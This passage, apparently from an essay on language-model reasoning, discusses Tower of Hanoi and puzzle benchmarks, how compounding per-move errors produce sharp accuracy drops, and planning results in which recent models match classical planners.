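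*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats the Apple results as serious evidence against language models, noting that a program solved the puzzle in 1957. It concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

We should expect a model's success rate to collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if its method never changes. By the earlier formula for compounding errors, a model that gets each move right with probability p has a $p^{2^n-1}$ chance of a perfect solution for n disks. An extra disk roughly squares this chance. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%, even though it makes each move as reliably as before.

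But one of Apple's findings doesn't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made its first mistake before move 50. The larger puzzle made even the early moves less reliable. Longer lists had the same effect in the looped networks of Liang and colleagues. This is a failure of length generalisation in the usual sense, and neither the token limit nor the number of moves explains it.

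### Puzzles in 2026

Newer models also fail once a problem is large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and satisfiability. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped sharply, often by more than half, at a point that depended on the task. Longer chains of thought didn't reliably improve accuracy, and a model that did better on one kind of puzzle didn't necessarily do better on others.

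For the Tower of Hanoi, the sharp drops are weak evidence that the models match patterns. Utsho and colleagues interpret the drops that way because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But their paper also gives the formula $p^{2^n-1}$ for the chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks when each move is correct with probability $p$. This formula predicts a sharp drop for any method that makes occasional mistakes and doesn't correct them.

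Results on planning are much better. A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and finding a plan can require a great deal of search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners. Earlier studies had found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning tasks.

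A model can therefore match specialised search programs on tasks of practical size and still make mistakes when writing out thousands of simple moves. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the sizes at which accuracy collapses have probably risen. On the Tower of Hanoi they should rise slowly, because each extra disk requires the error rate per move to halve. A model that can run code avoids this problem by writing a short program that produces the moves. For satisfiability it can call a solver, and Selsam and colleagues note that modern solvers handle some practical formulas with millions of variables. This moves the search out of the network, but the solver still needs exponential time on the hardest formulas.
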